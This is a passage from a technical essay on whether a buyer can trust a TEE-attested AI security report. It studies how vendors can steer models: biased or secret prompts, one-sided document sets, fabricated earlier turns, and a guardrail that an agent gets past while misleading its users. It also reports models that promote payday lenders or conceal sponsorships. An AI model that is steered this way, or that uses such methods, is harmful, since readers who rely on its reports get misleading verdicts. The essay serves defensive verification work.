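The models could catch most of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim against the code in a separate step, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. Showing the refuted claims to the model during the audit raised its detection rate under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent in a preplanned test. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and not significant. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify looked very effective at first, but the benefit did not hold up on new functions. A pipeline with a separate checking step is therefore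 a better test than one that relies on a cautious prompt, and the designers can put that step into the measured software.

Documents can also influence a model without containing anything false. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, gave models short, ordinary posts for and against remote work and asked them to recommend a company policy. With a balanced set of 50 posts, Llama 3.2-3B recommended a remote-first policy every time. With 40 pro-office and 10 neutral posts, it switched to a hybrid policy in 34 of 50 trials. Reordering the balanced set had no significant effect. Gemma 4 recommended a hybrid policy in all 300 trials, whatever it read.

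Usman then gave one-sided collections of 45 posts to more models and scored their recommendations from 0 (office) to 2 (remote). The choice of posts moved Granite 4 by a full point on company policy. Three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.6 models shifted much less, and none of their shifts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. However, the largest was 0.4 points, and each condition had only 20 runs. Selections of five posts still had measurable effects on these agents. Usman also tried warning seven open-weight models that an untrusted system had chosen the documents, but this did not reliably help.

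*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that one-sided arguments moved models towards that side on a range of controversial questions. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), by contrast, biased prompts changed about half of the documents that a fact-checking system retrieved, but its verdicts shifted by only 0 to 4 percent. One likely reason is that a factual claim often has an answer that many different documents support, while a policy question depends on how the model weighs the arguments. A security report involves both factual questions, such as whether a function checks its input, and less clear-cut ones, such as whether the remaining weaknesses justify a "fail".

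The apparent source and the order of documents can also affect what models report. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences for particular sources can outweigh the content, even when the prompt tells the models to ignore those preferences. Wadi and Ma (2026) studied the order of listings in 7,000 simulated search sessions with five models. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models used less reasoning effort, so a vendor that controls this setting could increase the effect of order by lowering it.

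The vendor could also use AI to write more persuasive documents. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model to persuade a fixed receiver model by choosing what to reveal about debate topics. The trained model was significantly more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to other receiver models. An attested model is also a fixed receiver, so a vendor that knows which model will write the report can practise on it beforehand, though the gains may not be the same for security reports.

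### When the model refuses

Some models decline to act against the reader's interests, and this can protect the buyer even when nobody has bound the instructions. Suppose she knows that the model read the vendor's real code but not what the vendor told it to do. A vendor with secure software can ask a neutral question and pass with probability 0.95. A vendor with insecure software has to ask for a pass. If the model obeys with probability c and otherwise judges the code honestly, insecure software passes with probability

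c + 0.10(1 − c).

This stays below the buyer's limit of 0.41 as long as c is less than about 0.34. So if a model refused two-thirds of such requests and the vendor had only one attempt, a pass would still be persuasive.

A model's refusals hinder a vendor that must make an improper request to get a pass, but not one that can submit clean code from a different product. Trained refusals can replace some of the binding of instructions, but the buyer still needs proof that the submitted code is the real product's code.

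Models differ greatly in how often they refuse. Wu and colleagues also had a user in financial trouble ask for advice while the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in 0 to 1 percent of cases, and every other model in the test did so in at least 60 percent. Maier and colleagues found promotion in all 200 trials with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and in 95.8 percent of trials with the open-weight models. These rates don't estimate c, because recommending loans is very different from reviewing code, but they show that the buyer would need to measure c for the particular model and task.

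Developers also publish rules about what their models should refuse. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lets operators (businesses that build products on Claude) restrict and adjust the model but not turn it against its users. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, includes honesty and transparency among its five main values. Limits on operators do little for the buyer, because the vendor is both operator and user, and the buyer only reads the report afterwards. A general commitment to honesty helps her more, because it applies no matter who reads the text.

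Answers without false statements can still leave out important information. Wu and colleagues detected no false claims about the flights in any model's answers. But when the models brought up a sponsored flight that the user had not asked for, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never promoted the payday lenders, failed to disclose it about 98 percent of the time. Refusals can also make the evidence less balanced. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, models declined to write material in support of potentially harmful claims but readily wrote material against them.

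Refusal offers the least protection when the vendor supplies only true and relevant documents but leaves out the unfavourable ones. Deepseek-chat could refute false assurances because it had the code. If the vendor supplies ten accurate documents about the product's strengths and withholds an old test log that shows a weakness in the login module, the model has no false claim to refute and no improper request to refuse. It can answer honestly from the documents it has and still approve insecure software.

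## What does binding the system prompt and the user's question prove?

Binding the system prompt and the user's question proves that the model received those exact words. This helps the buyer only if she can read the words or check something about them, and only if no other text reached the model by a different route.

Researchers and companies have built several ways to bind a prompt, and the buyer learns more from some than from others. At a minimum, the attestation covers the prompt's hash, so the vendor can't swap the prompt afterwards. If the buyer also has the text, she can check it against the hash and judge the wording herself. A vendor that wants to keep its prompt secret can instead prove that the prompt, or the resulting report, passed some test.

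A prompt that is fixed but secret does not make a pass more convincing. Suppose the vendor publishes the hash of its prompt before it knows whether its software is secure, and the attestation later proves that the model used that prompt. If the buyer approved after a pass, the vendor would do best with a prompt that always produces one, and the buyer couldn't detect this from the hash. So she should ignore the report. Kamenica and Gentzkow's figure of 0.6 requires the buyer to see which test the vendor chose. The hash is still useful in a later dispute, because a court or an auditor who obtains the prompt can confirm that the model used it.

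### Measuring the prompt at launch

The simplest design puts the prompt inside the software that the TEE measures when it starts, as Bicakci's grant-evaluation design does with its scoring rubric and prompt template. If the developers also publish that software, the buyer can confirm the measurement and read the prompt.

One measurement then covers the standing prompt behind every report the system produces, but it can't cover the user's question, which arrives after launch. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, describe the same problem for gateways, services that pass requests on to various AI providers. A gateway's available providers, permissions and prices change more often than its code, so measuring the code doesn't show what a particular request authorised.

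Their design measures only the program that enforces the rules. The client sends its request and rules later, over an encrypted channel. The program then signs a record that covers the request, the providers it tried and the complete response. The client has to check this record against its own saved copy of the request, not a copy that arrives with the record. In the vendor's case, the buyer has no saved copy, because the vendor sent the request.

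### Signing each request and reply

A signature on each exchange can cover the user's question as well as the system prompt. *TEE Verification*, documentation from the commercial AI service NanoGPT, gives sample code for models that run in a TEE.

1. The user's software fetches an attestation with a fresh nonce and notes the address that identifies the enclave's signing key.
2. It writes a request containing the model's name, the system prompt and the question, computes the request's hash, and sends the request.
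3. It computes the hash of the reply.
4. It fetches the signature for that exchange and checks that it comes from the enclave's key.

The user should also compare the two hashes with the text that the enclave signed. NanoGPT's sample script prints the hashes but doesn't compare them with the signed text, so someone who runs it unchanged learns only that the enclave signed something, not that it signed this request and this reply. The comparison matters because, according to the documentation, gateways outside the enclave may handle the request in readable form. A gateway that can read a request may also be able to change it.

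A buyer who receives a report from the vendor should insist on a joint hash of the question x and the response r. The system that Jin and colleagues built can sign either Hash(x, r) or, where nobody needs proof of the question, Hash(r). With Hash(x, r), the buyer needs both texts to recompute the hash, so she can't verify the report until the vendor gives her the question. With Hash(r), or with separate hashes for the two texts, the vendor can prove that the report is genuine without revealing the question.

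A hash may also fail to hide a prompt. *AEX* points out that an observer can guess a predictable request by hashing likely candidates. If the vendor claims to have used a well-known standard prompt, the buyer could check the claim in the same way, by hashing that prompt and seeing whether it matches. The vendor can prevent such guessing by adding a random number to the request before hashing it.

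### Linking the prompt, the inputs, the model and the output

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* links several signatures in a chain. Its system runs a model in a TEE for parties who don't trust one another with their data. With π for the system prompt and y for the output, the main signatures are

σ_model = Sign(Hash(model weights), nonce)

σ_input = Sign(Hash(input), nonce)

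σ_inference = Sign(Hash(π, σ_input, σ_model, y), nonce).

The third signature incorporates the first two, so replacing the model or any committed input invalidates it. Two more signatures cover the steps after the model answers. A second model checks the output for private information, and if it finds any, the recipient gets its rewritten version instead. Because these steps are signed, the recipient can tell an attested rewrite from an edit by the operator.

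The chain adds little running time. Hashing the weights of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took about a minute and happened only once, at startup. In the question-answering tests, signing with the hardware added 0.07 to 0.13 percent to the running time, and signing with a key that the TEE had generated added less than 0.01 percent.

Even so, the chain does not reveal the prompt. If the system prompt is private, the paper assumes that its owner has published a hash that others can use to check the signature. Here the vendor owns the prompt, so the buyer would have proof that it was fixed but would not know what it said.

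### Choosing which parts of a request to sign

*AEX* is designed for ordinary AI services, with or without a TEE. It responds partly to an audit that found 17 unofficial services, used in 187 research papers, that claimed to offer well-known companies' models. In nearly half of the audit's identity checks, the service did not appear to be running the model it advertised.

With AEX, the provider or a trusted gateway adds a signed statement to each reply, linking a hash of the request to a hash of the output. A request consists of named fields, such as the model, the messages and the temperature. The client chooses which of them the hash covers:

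- **full** covers the whole request.
- **top_level_exclude** covers everything except the fields that the client names, which is useful if a gateway routinely adds a tracking number.
- **top_level_include** covers only the fields that the client names.

The third mode also records which of the named fields were absent. Suppose the client names "tools" but sends a request without that field. If a gateway then adds a web-search tool, the request no longer matches the hash and the check fails.

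Letting the client choose which parts of the request to cover makes sense if the client wants to protect itself. Here the client is the vendor, which could cover the model's name and the temperature but leave out the messages, which contain its prompt and question. AEX also hashes the choice of mode, so the vendor can't misreport it later, but the buyer has to check the mode before she relies on the signature.

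Services also rewrite requests for legitimate reasons, such as filling in default settings or adding policy text. In AEX, each trusted intermediary that changes a request signs a receipt with the request's hashes before and after the change. The receipts must form an unbroken chain from the client's request to the "effective" request that the service ran, with the same mode and nonce throughout. The buyer learns from the chain that somebody rewrote the request and who signed for it, but not what the rewrite added, because a receipt contains hashes and at most a short policy label. To judge the change, she needs the text of the effective request.

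As the paper states, receipts don't rule out hidden prompts. A dishonest provider could add instructions without issuing a receipt and sign the exchange as usual. To be sure there are no hidden prompts, the buyer needs measured code that she or someone she trusts has inspected, and that allows nothing to be added after hashing and before the model receives the input. The paper suggests combining a TEE, which proves which software is running, with AEX, which ties that software to the exact request and reply.

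AEX has so far run only as a prototype. It passed all 60 of its automated tests, which covered tampering and cut-off replies, and the median check took less than 2 milliseconds. The tests used a simulator that produced fixed output instead of a real model.

### Checking a prompt that stays secret

A vendor may refuse to show its prompt because the wording is commercially valuable. Jin and colleagues built a system that lets the vendor keep the prompt secret and still prove that a public guardrail checked the reply. The measured wrapper handles all input to and output from the developer's agent, but the agent loads later and its prompt could contain any instruction. The team's tampering tests did not include changing that prompt, because the design lets the developer change it freely.

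The team measured the system's speed with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The two guardrails were a content filter and a fact-checker that looks up a reply's claims on the web.

| Step | In the TEE | Without a TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Writing a reply, content-filter test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Fact-checker | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
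| Writing a reply, fact-checker test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

These are averages, and the times varied widely between requests. Creating the attestation took another tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much to rent as a small ordinary one, mainly because the guardrail and everything it depends on have to fit in the enclave's memory.

How much a proven guardrail is worth depends on how often it makes mistakes. The fact-checker flagged 81 percent of the non-factual replies, but it also flagged 39 percent of the factual ones. Suppose those rates applied to security verdicts, the vendor's secret prompt always made the model write "pass", and each vendor had one attempt. A true pass would get through 61 percent of the time and a false one 19 percent of the time, so the buyer's belief after a pass would be

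0.3 × 0.61 / (0.3 × 0.61 + 0.7 × 0.19) ≈ 0.58.

She would approve, even though she had never seen the prompt and the filter is quite inaccurate.

This margin is thin, because the report would be worthless to her if the vendor could get false passes through more than about 26 percent of the time. The guardrail has to be open source so that outsiders can compute its measurement, but this also lets the vendor practice getting past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets past its guardrail and misleads its users while presenting a valid proof. A web search is also unlikely to settle whether an unreleased product's login module is safe, and a fact-checker has nothing to flag in a report that is accurate but one-sided.

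Even with the proof, the developer's agent might bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave, so the team suggests restricting the part that loads later to plain prompt text. In the tests, the wrapper called GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The measured code shows which service the wrapper called, but the user has to trust that service to run the model it advertises.

A more direct approach would be to have a second model read the secret prompt inside the TEE and sign a verdict on whether it favours one side. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* already uses a model in a similar way, to check outputs for private information. That model caught between 75 and 98 percent of real leaks, depending on the task and the model it was checking. A checker for biased prompts would probably do worse against a vendor that had privately tried many wordings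 on it.

### Why publishing a prompt is weaker than binding it

A company can also publish its prompt without using cryptography. xAI began publishing Grok's prompt after the prompt change of May 2025.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on the social network X, and it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about South Africa, as Newsday (2025) reported. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because the replies made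 nearly the same points whatever people asked.

xAI explained itself nearly two days later, in a statement that VentureBeat quotes in full. According to xAI, an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing prompts without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that the company did not explain how the change had been possible.

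This was the second such incident in three months. In February 2025, an instruction in Grok's prompt had made it ignore sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone.

The May change was clumsy enough for users to notice within hours. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, is more concerned about subtler changes. It recommends that other companies publish their prompts and that governments consider requiring this.

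Within two months, xAI's published prompts turned out to be incomplete. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed an instruction in its prompt not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) pointed out that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public files by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates.

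People who read the public files had no way to discover the missing line, because they couldn't see what xAI's servers were running. If each reply had come with an attested hash of its prompt, anyone could have compared it with the hash of the published text and found the mismatch on the first affected reply, though this would not have stopped an employee from changing the prompt. Publishing and binding work best together, because the publication gives the buyer the text and the attested hash proves that the model used it.

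Published prompts can also have gaps by design. The GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself there, lists the prompts as Jinja templates, which contain blanks and conditions that software fills in or applies for each conversation. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a post on a Chinese developer site, reproduces the Grok 3 template, which has a switch called "enable_memory". When the switch is on, the prompt includes a line telling the model that it has access to details of the user's earlier conversations. Someone reading the template can't tell whether the switch is on or what the memory contains.

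The vendor could use a template in the same way. Suppose a public template reads "Assess the security of the following product", followed by a blank for a description. The vendor could write in the blank that independent auditors have already found the product free of flaws. The template's hash would still match. The signature therefore has to cover the completed prompt, as in Bicakci's design, which signs a hash of the full model input.

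AI companies can also add text to their customers' requests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI's repository includes prompts that it adds before the requests of customers who use Grok through its programming interface (API). A vendor could therefore hand over its whole prompt in good faith without giving the buyer everything the model read. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps and logs changes to them, but these prompts do not apply to its API, and the published versions leave out descriptions of the model's tools. As of November 2025, the institute found no such disclosure for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

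### Rules that ask vendors to disclose prompts

Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, covers language models that US federal agencies buy. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt or, instead, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents.

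The memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, agencies should request an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way for users to give feedback. The list doesn't include the system prompt, though agencies may ask for more. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, according to Digital Policy Alert. Lawfare criticised the memorandum for giving vendors flexibility over what information they provide and letting them evaluate their own performance.

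The European Union's code of practice for AI developers is more specific. Companies that sign it agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model, along with the principles the model should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions.

These rules require a document but not proof that it matches what is running. They also apply to the companies that develop or supply the models, so they probably don't cover a software vendor that writes its own prompt for a security report. They may still discourage lying if a false disclosure has legal consequences.

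### Who asked the question?

The same signature is more useful to someone who asked the question than to someone who receives a forwarded answer. A buyer who sends the question herself can compare the hash of her own copy with the one in the attestation and detect any change made by a gateway, the operator or the vendor.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes an application in which one party loads a private document into the TEE and other parties send questions about it. Each of them can confirm that the model answered the question they sent. The buyer could question the vendor's code this way without seeing it. She would also have to check the system prompt, because a hidden instruction could bias the answer to even a neutral question.

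If the vendor asks and then forwards the answer, the signature proves only that the vendor asked what it asked. A leading question gets just as valid a signature as a neutral one. Consider again the model that judges the real code honestly unless the vendor asks for a pass, and suppose it obeys half of such requests. Insecure software then passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55, and the buyer's belief after a pass is

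0.285 / (0.285 + 0.7 × 0.55) ≈ 0.43,

which is too low for her to approve.

If the vendor has to show the question, she can reject every report that came from a leading question. The vendor's best choice is then to ask a neutral one, and her belief after a pass returns to 0.80. She may not even have to demand to see the question. A vendor that asked a neutral question gains by showing it, so she can assume that a vendor that withholds its question asked a leading one. This inference is weaker if honest vendors also have reasons to withhold the question, such as protecting a valuable prompt.

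She also has to recognise a harmful prompt, which would be hard if it looked as innocent as Hackenburg and colleagues' request for facts and evidence. And a vendor can try many neutral-looking prompts and forward only the most favourable result.

### Earlier turns and memory

The model's answer also depends on the earlier turns of the conversation. In many services, the user's software resends the whole conversation with each request, so a hash of the full request covers those turns. The buyer then has to read all of them, not just the last question.

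Those earlier turns may not be genuine, because interfaces of this kind generally accept whatever conversation the caller supplies, including replies the model never wrote. The vendor could insert an invented reply in which the model has already inspected the login module and found no problems. A signature on the final request proves that the model read this reply, but not that the model wrote it. To prove that the model wrote the earlier replies, the vendor would need a separate signature for each one.

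Other services keep the conversation, or a memory of the user, on their own servers. The request may then contain little more than the new question, and its hash doesn't cover whatever the service adds from storage. The vendor could spend one session explaining away the weakness in its login module, ask a neutral question in the next, and show the buyer only the second request, which would look fair.

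The buyer can protect herself by accepting only reports from a pipeline whose measured code starts a new conversation with memory switched off. She could also require a hash of everything the model read, including the stored text, and ask to see that text. The record of absent fields in *AEX* helps if the service uses memory only when a request turns it on, but not if memory is on by default.

### Letting the receiver write the prompt

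If the buyer supplies the system prompt and the question herself, the vendor provides only the code and documents, and she doesn't have to judge the vendor's wording. Controlling the question alone can make a large difference. In Maier and colleagues' flight experiment, the neutral comparison table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations, even though the biased system prompt was still in place.

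Most buyers are not experts in writing prompts for security reviews, so an industry body or a regulator could publish a standard prompt. Each buyer would then only need to check that the hash in the attestation matches the published hash. Jin and colleagues propose something similar for guardrails, because they expect that most users will not evaluate a guardrail themselves. They want researchers to establish which guardrails count as best practice through shared benchmarks and adversarial testing. A standard prompt would still need blanks for details such as the product's name and version. Its designers should keep those blanks short and restrict what can be entered, so that nobody can fit an argument into them.

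If the prompt is public, the vendor can run the same model with the same prompt on draft after draft of its documentation until one passes. A question that the buyer writes for the occasion is harder to prepare for, especially if the vendor has to commit to its files first. The vendor would send hashes of its files, the buyer would then reveal her question, and the TEE would reject any file that didn't match its hash. This order seems practical because the chain in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* already fixes each input before the model runs.

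The vendor could still guess roughly what a security reviewer would ask. It would also still choose the files, and if it commits to clean code from a different product, that code will pass the review even if the buyer writes the question.

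## Can it be proved which documents the model was given?

A buyer can get proof of where a document came from, which collection the retrieval software searched, and whether the software ran the search correctly. Different teams have built these three proofs, and a pipeline can combine them. The vendor may still have chosen a flattering collection or a leading query when the buyer has all three.

If the vendor hands over a few files, a signature on the full model input is enough to prove what the model was given. But the vendor may have edited those files beforehand. If the documentation runs to thousands of pages, software picks out a few passages for the model, so the buyer also has to know how it picked them.

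### Where did a document come from?

Suppose an independent laboratory tested the vendor's login module and posted the results on its customer website. The vendor downloads the results page and gives it to the attested model. A hash of the page shows that nobody changed it after it was hashed, but the vendor could have deleted a paragraph before hashing it.

The vendor's browser used a secure connection, so the vendor knows that the page came from the laboratory, but it can't prove this to the buyer. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, protects data with a key that the website and the browser share. The vendor therefore holds the key and can use it to forge data that passes TLS's checks, so a recording of the connection doesn't prove to the buyer where the page came from. A screenshot is even easier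 to forge.

Websites could solve this by signing the pages they send. Some already sign login credentials, but most sign nothing else. Oracles avoid the problem without any change to the website, by keeping the shared key from the person who wants to prove something.

Town Crier, the first oracle of this kind, uses a TEE. The vendor sends the enclave the website's address, its encrypted password and a question about the page. The enclave opens the connection itself, so the connection's key never leaves the enclave. It then returns the answer with an attestation.

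DECO needs no special hardware. The vendor and the oracle set up the connection to the website through a joint calculation that leaves neither with the whole key. The vendor then requests the page and commits to the encrypted reply, which it could not have forged without the whole key. Finally, it gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the vendor could prove that the page lists no critical flaws and keep the rest private. The industry calls such tools zkTLS.

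Another version needs less computation because it skips the joint calculation. The oracle instead relays the traffic and records the encrypted data. However, someone who can divert internet traffic between the oracle and the website could deceive the oracle, so Allen and colleagues recommend the joint calculation when the stakes are high.

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) tested zkTLS-style proofs on AI agents that call outside services. The overhead was modest, typically less than three times a direct call. Relaying the request through a TEE added even less overhead, and they consider it good enough for public data such as prices. They also applied the proofs to AI companies' own interfaces. This way, a vendor could prove which request it sent to a company's model and what came back, even if the company offers no attestation. The buyer would still have to trust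 the company to run the model it names.

An oracle can prove where a document came from, but not that it is true. If a weather site reports rain in New York, the oracle can show only that the site reported it. So an oracle is useful for documents from the laboratory's website but nearly useless for those from the vendor's own, where the vendor can post whatever it likes.

### Joining an authentic document to a fixed model

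An authentic document helps the buyer only if the model was given it. *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (Juels and Koushanfar, 2024) proposes "protected pipelines", or props, to prove that a model was run on authentic data. In the paper's example, Bob applies for a loan. He fetches his financial records X from his bank and runs the lender's model M on them. He then sends the lender only the decision Y and a proof that X came from an approved bank and that Y = M(X).

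Both halves of the proof must be about the same X. Otherwise Bob could fetch his real records, prove they are authentic, and then run the model on invented ones.

The proof must also "pin" the model by identifying both M and the environment it ran in, including settings, random seeds and any processing before or after the model. Juels and Koushanfar accept a weaker form, in which the proof shows only that a named service, such as ChatGPT, produced the answer. This is less useful to a buyer who wants to test the model herself, because such services often change without notice.

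Props also let the user remove part of a document before the model reads it. The user applies a filter f, and the model receives X′ = f(X) with a proof that X′ came from the authentic X through that filter. A patient might remove her name and address from a medical record, and the vendor might remove the paragraph about the login module from the laboratory report. The recipient learns which filter the user applied and can refuse any that is not on an approved list. The buyer should do so, because the proof is still valid when the vendor has removed that paragraph.

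### Which collection did the software search?

A vendor can commit to a whole collection of documents with one short hash, usually by building a Merkle tree. Software hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any document changes the root. To show that a particular document is in the collection, the vendor supplies only the hashes along its path to the root, about 20 for a million documents.

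*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses such trees to give each version of a document database its own public identifier. The operator publishes a new identifier with each update, and these identifiers form a version history. This guards against an operator that answers from an old snapshot while claiming to use the latest one.

V3DB does not establish which identifier is current. Qiu and colleagues leave that to the application, which could use signed notices or a transparency log, a public list that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. The buyer needs something like this because a hash contains no date. Without a public record, the vendor could also prepare several collections and later name the one that gives the best report.

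The root doesn't reveal the documents, so a vendor can still commit to a one-sided collection, as it can to a one-sided secret prompt. The commitment helps more if the vendor makes it before seeing the buyer's question. In a dispute, an auditor can open the collection and look for the test log.

### How the software finds passages

Retrieval software converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. The software converts the query the same way and returns the k passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

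Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an illustration. Suppose the first number measures how much a passage concerns logins, and the second whether it is favourable. The vendor's collection contains a marketing page at (0.8, 0.8), an encryption summary at (0.7, 0.5) and a test log that describes a flaw at (0.9, −0.8). The query "How strong is the login module?" lies at (0.9, 0.7). Its squared distance from the marketing page is

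(0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.02.

The distance is 0.08 for the encryption summary and 2.25 for the test log. With k = 2, the model receives the marketing page and the summary but not the log.

Comparing a query with every one of millions of passages is slow, so most systems compare it with only some of them. One method sorts the passages into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters nearest to the query. Another, called HNSW, links each passage to some of its neighbours in a graph with several layers. The search starts in the sparse top layer, moves from passage to passage as long as it gets closer to the query, then drops a layer and continues. In the bottom layer, which holds every passage, it keeps a list of the best candidates so far and explores their neighbours.

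Both methods are approximate and can miss the closest passage. An operator can also cheat by stopping the search early or pushing unwelcome results down the list, and the recipient would see nothing wrong.

### Proving that the search ran correctly

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that the returned passages are exactly what the agreed method finds in the committed collection, without revealing the collection. They take a lot of computation because the operator has to write the search as a fixed set of equations that covers every path the program could have taken, not just the one it took. A full comparison of one query with a million vectors of 128 numbers each would need 128 million squared differences.

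V3DB proves that a cluster search was done correctly. Sorting the candidates inside the proof would be slow, so the operator sorts them outside it and supplies the sorted list. The proof then checks that this list has the same entries as the unsorted one, that the first k are in order, and that none of the rest is closer to the query than those k. In the largest test, with room for 65,536 vectors, this cut the proving time from 527 seconds to 24. Checking the proof took about 11 milliseconds, but producing it needed 447 gibibytes of memory.

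A search can be proved to have run correctly and still miss the best match. On SIFT1M, a standard set of a million vectors that describe images, the most accurate setting examined 64 of 8,192 clusters. It ranked the true nearest vector first in only 50 percent of queries, though that vector was among the top 100 in 96 percent. If documents behaved similarly and the model read only a few passages, a fully proven search would often miss the most relevant one.

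Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, prove the more accurate HNSW search. They made it affordable with three changes:

1. The operator prepares the committed tables of vectors and links once, in advance. Proving that a visited passage is really in the index then costs the same however large the index is.
2. The search runs for a fixed number of steps and keeps a candidate list of fixed size. Avramov and colleagues prove that it gives the same result as ordinary HNSW if the number of steps is large enough.
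3. One combined check replaces a separate check for each step.

Atlas produced a proof in 0.8 seconds for a query over the million vectors of SIFT1M. The proof is 16.5 kilobytes, and the client can check it in 40 milliseconds. With 100 million vectors, proving took 2.0 seconds. In both cases, the search found the true nearest vector more than 90 percent of the time.

Those vectors have only 128 numbers, and longer ones take more time. With 960 numbers per vector, proving took 36.7 seconds and checking took 1.9 seconds. Avramov and colleagues' test with text, in which a model answered questions from retrieved passages, is a better guide to the vendor's case. Each proof took 13.3 seconds at the most accurate setting. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds but lowered answer quality by 3.5 to 6.1 points on a 100-point scale.

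Three other systems appeared in 2026. *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues) proves that a cluster search was done correctly, and was tested on 37 gigabytes of data. *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues) presents the first proof of this type designed specifically for HNSW. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues) also searches clusters but compares the query with the full vectors, whereas V3DB compares it with compressed versions.

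| System | Search method | Test collection | Time to prove one query |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriRAG | Clusters | 37 GB of data | 96 s |
| zkRAG | Graph | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 50 s, on a single thread |
| V3DB | Clusters, compressed vectors | 65,536 vectors of 256 numbers | 24 s |
| VERIF | Clusters, full vectors | 8 million vectors of 768 numbers | 11.6 s |
| Atlas | Graph | 1 million vectors of 960 numbers | 36.7 s |
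| Atlas | Graph | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 0.8 s |
| Atlas | Graph | 100 million vectors of 128 numbers | 2.0 s |

The teams used different machines and accuracy targets, so the table gives only a rough ranking. Avramov and colleagues made closer comparisons on similar processors. On a single thread, Atlas took 18.6 seconds and zkRAG took 51.5. On one question-answering test, Atlas scored 60.3 in 2.5 seconds per query, compared with VeriRAG's 46.9 in 6.6 seconds. zkRAG also reveals how many steps the search took in each layer, which Atlas hides. Avramov and colleagues did not compare Atlas with VERIF, which came out a few weeks earlier.

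Any of these times is acceptable for a security report, because a buyer who reads it a week later will not mind if the proofs took a minute.

### A correct search of a badly built index

Atlas proves that a result is correct relative to the committed index, but not that the operator built the index properly. Avramov and colleagues call that question "orthogonal" to their work.

This lets the vendor hide the test log inside the collection. HNSW reaches a passage only through links from other passages, so the vendor could include the log, commit to the whole collection and build the graph with no links to the log. No search would find it, but every proof would be valid, and an auditor who checked the list of documents would see the log on it.

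A cluster index has the same gap. The vendor could file the log's vector under a distant cluster that relevant queries never reach. The V3DB proof checks the contents of the clusters searched, but not whether each vector belongs there. It could hardly require each vector to be in its nearest cluster, because V3DB moves vectors out of overfull clusters. On SIFT1M, it moved 9,165 of the million vectors.

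The vendor could also tamper with the embeddings, since these proofs start from vectors, not text. If the vendor gave the test log the vector of a page about office furniture, the search would rank the log as irrelevant. Qiu and colleagues also take the query's vector as given, but it is easier to check because a buyer who knows the query and the embedding model can recompute it.

Avramov and colleagues note that existing techniques could prove that the graph's links connect vectors that are close. A simpler remedy is to have measured software in a TEE compute the embeddings and build the index from the original documents. For a few hundred documents, the software could skip the index and either compare the query with every passage or give the model all the documents.

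The passages also have to reach the model unchanged. A vendor could prove that it searched honestly and then paste different text into the prompt. VERIF includes a step that ties the search to the retrieved text. With the other systems, the buyer should check that the signed model input contains the passages the proof covers.

### Trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs?

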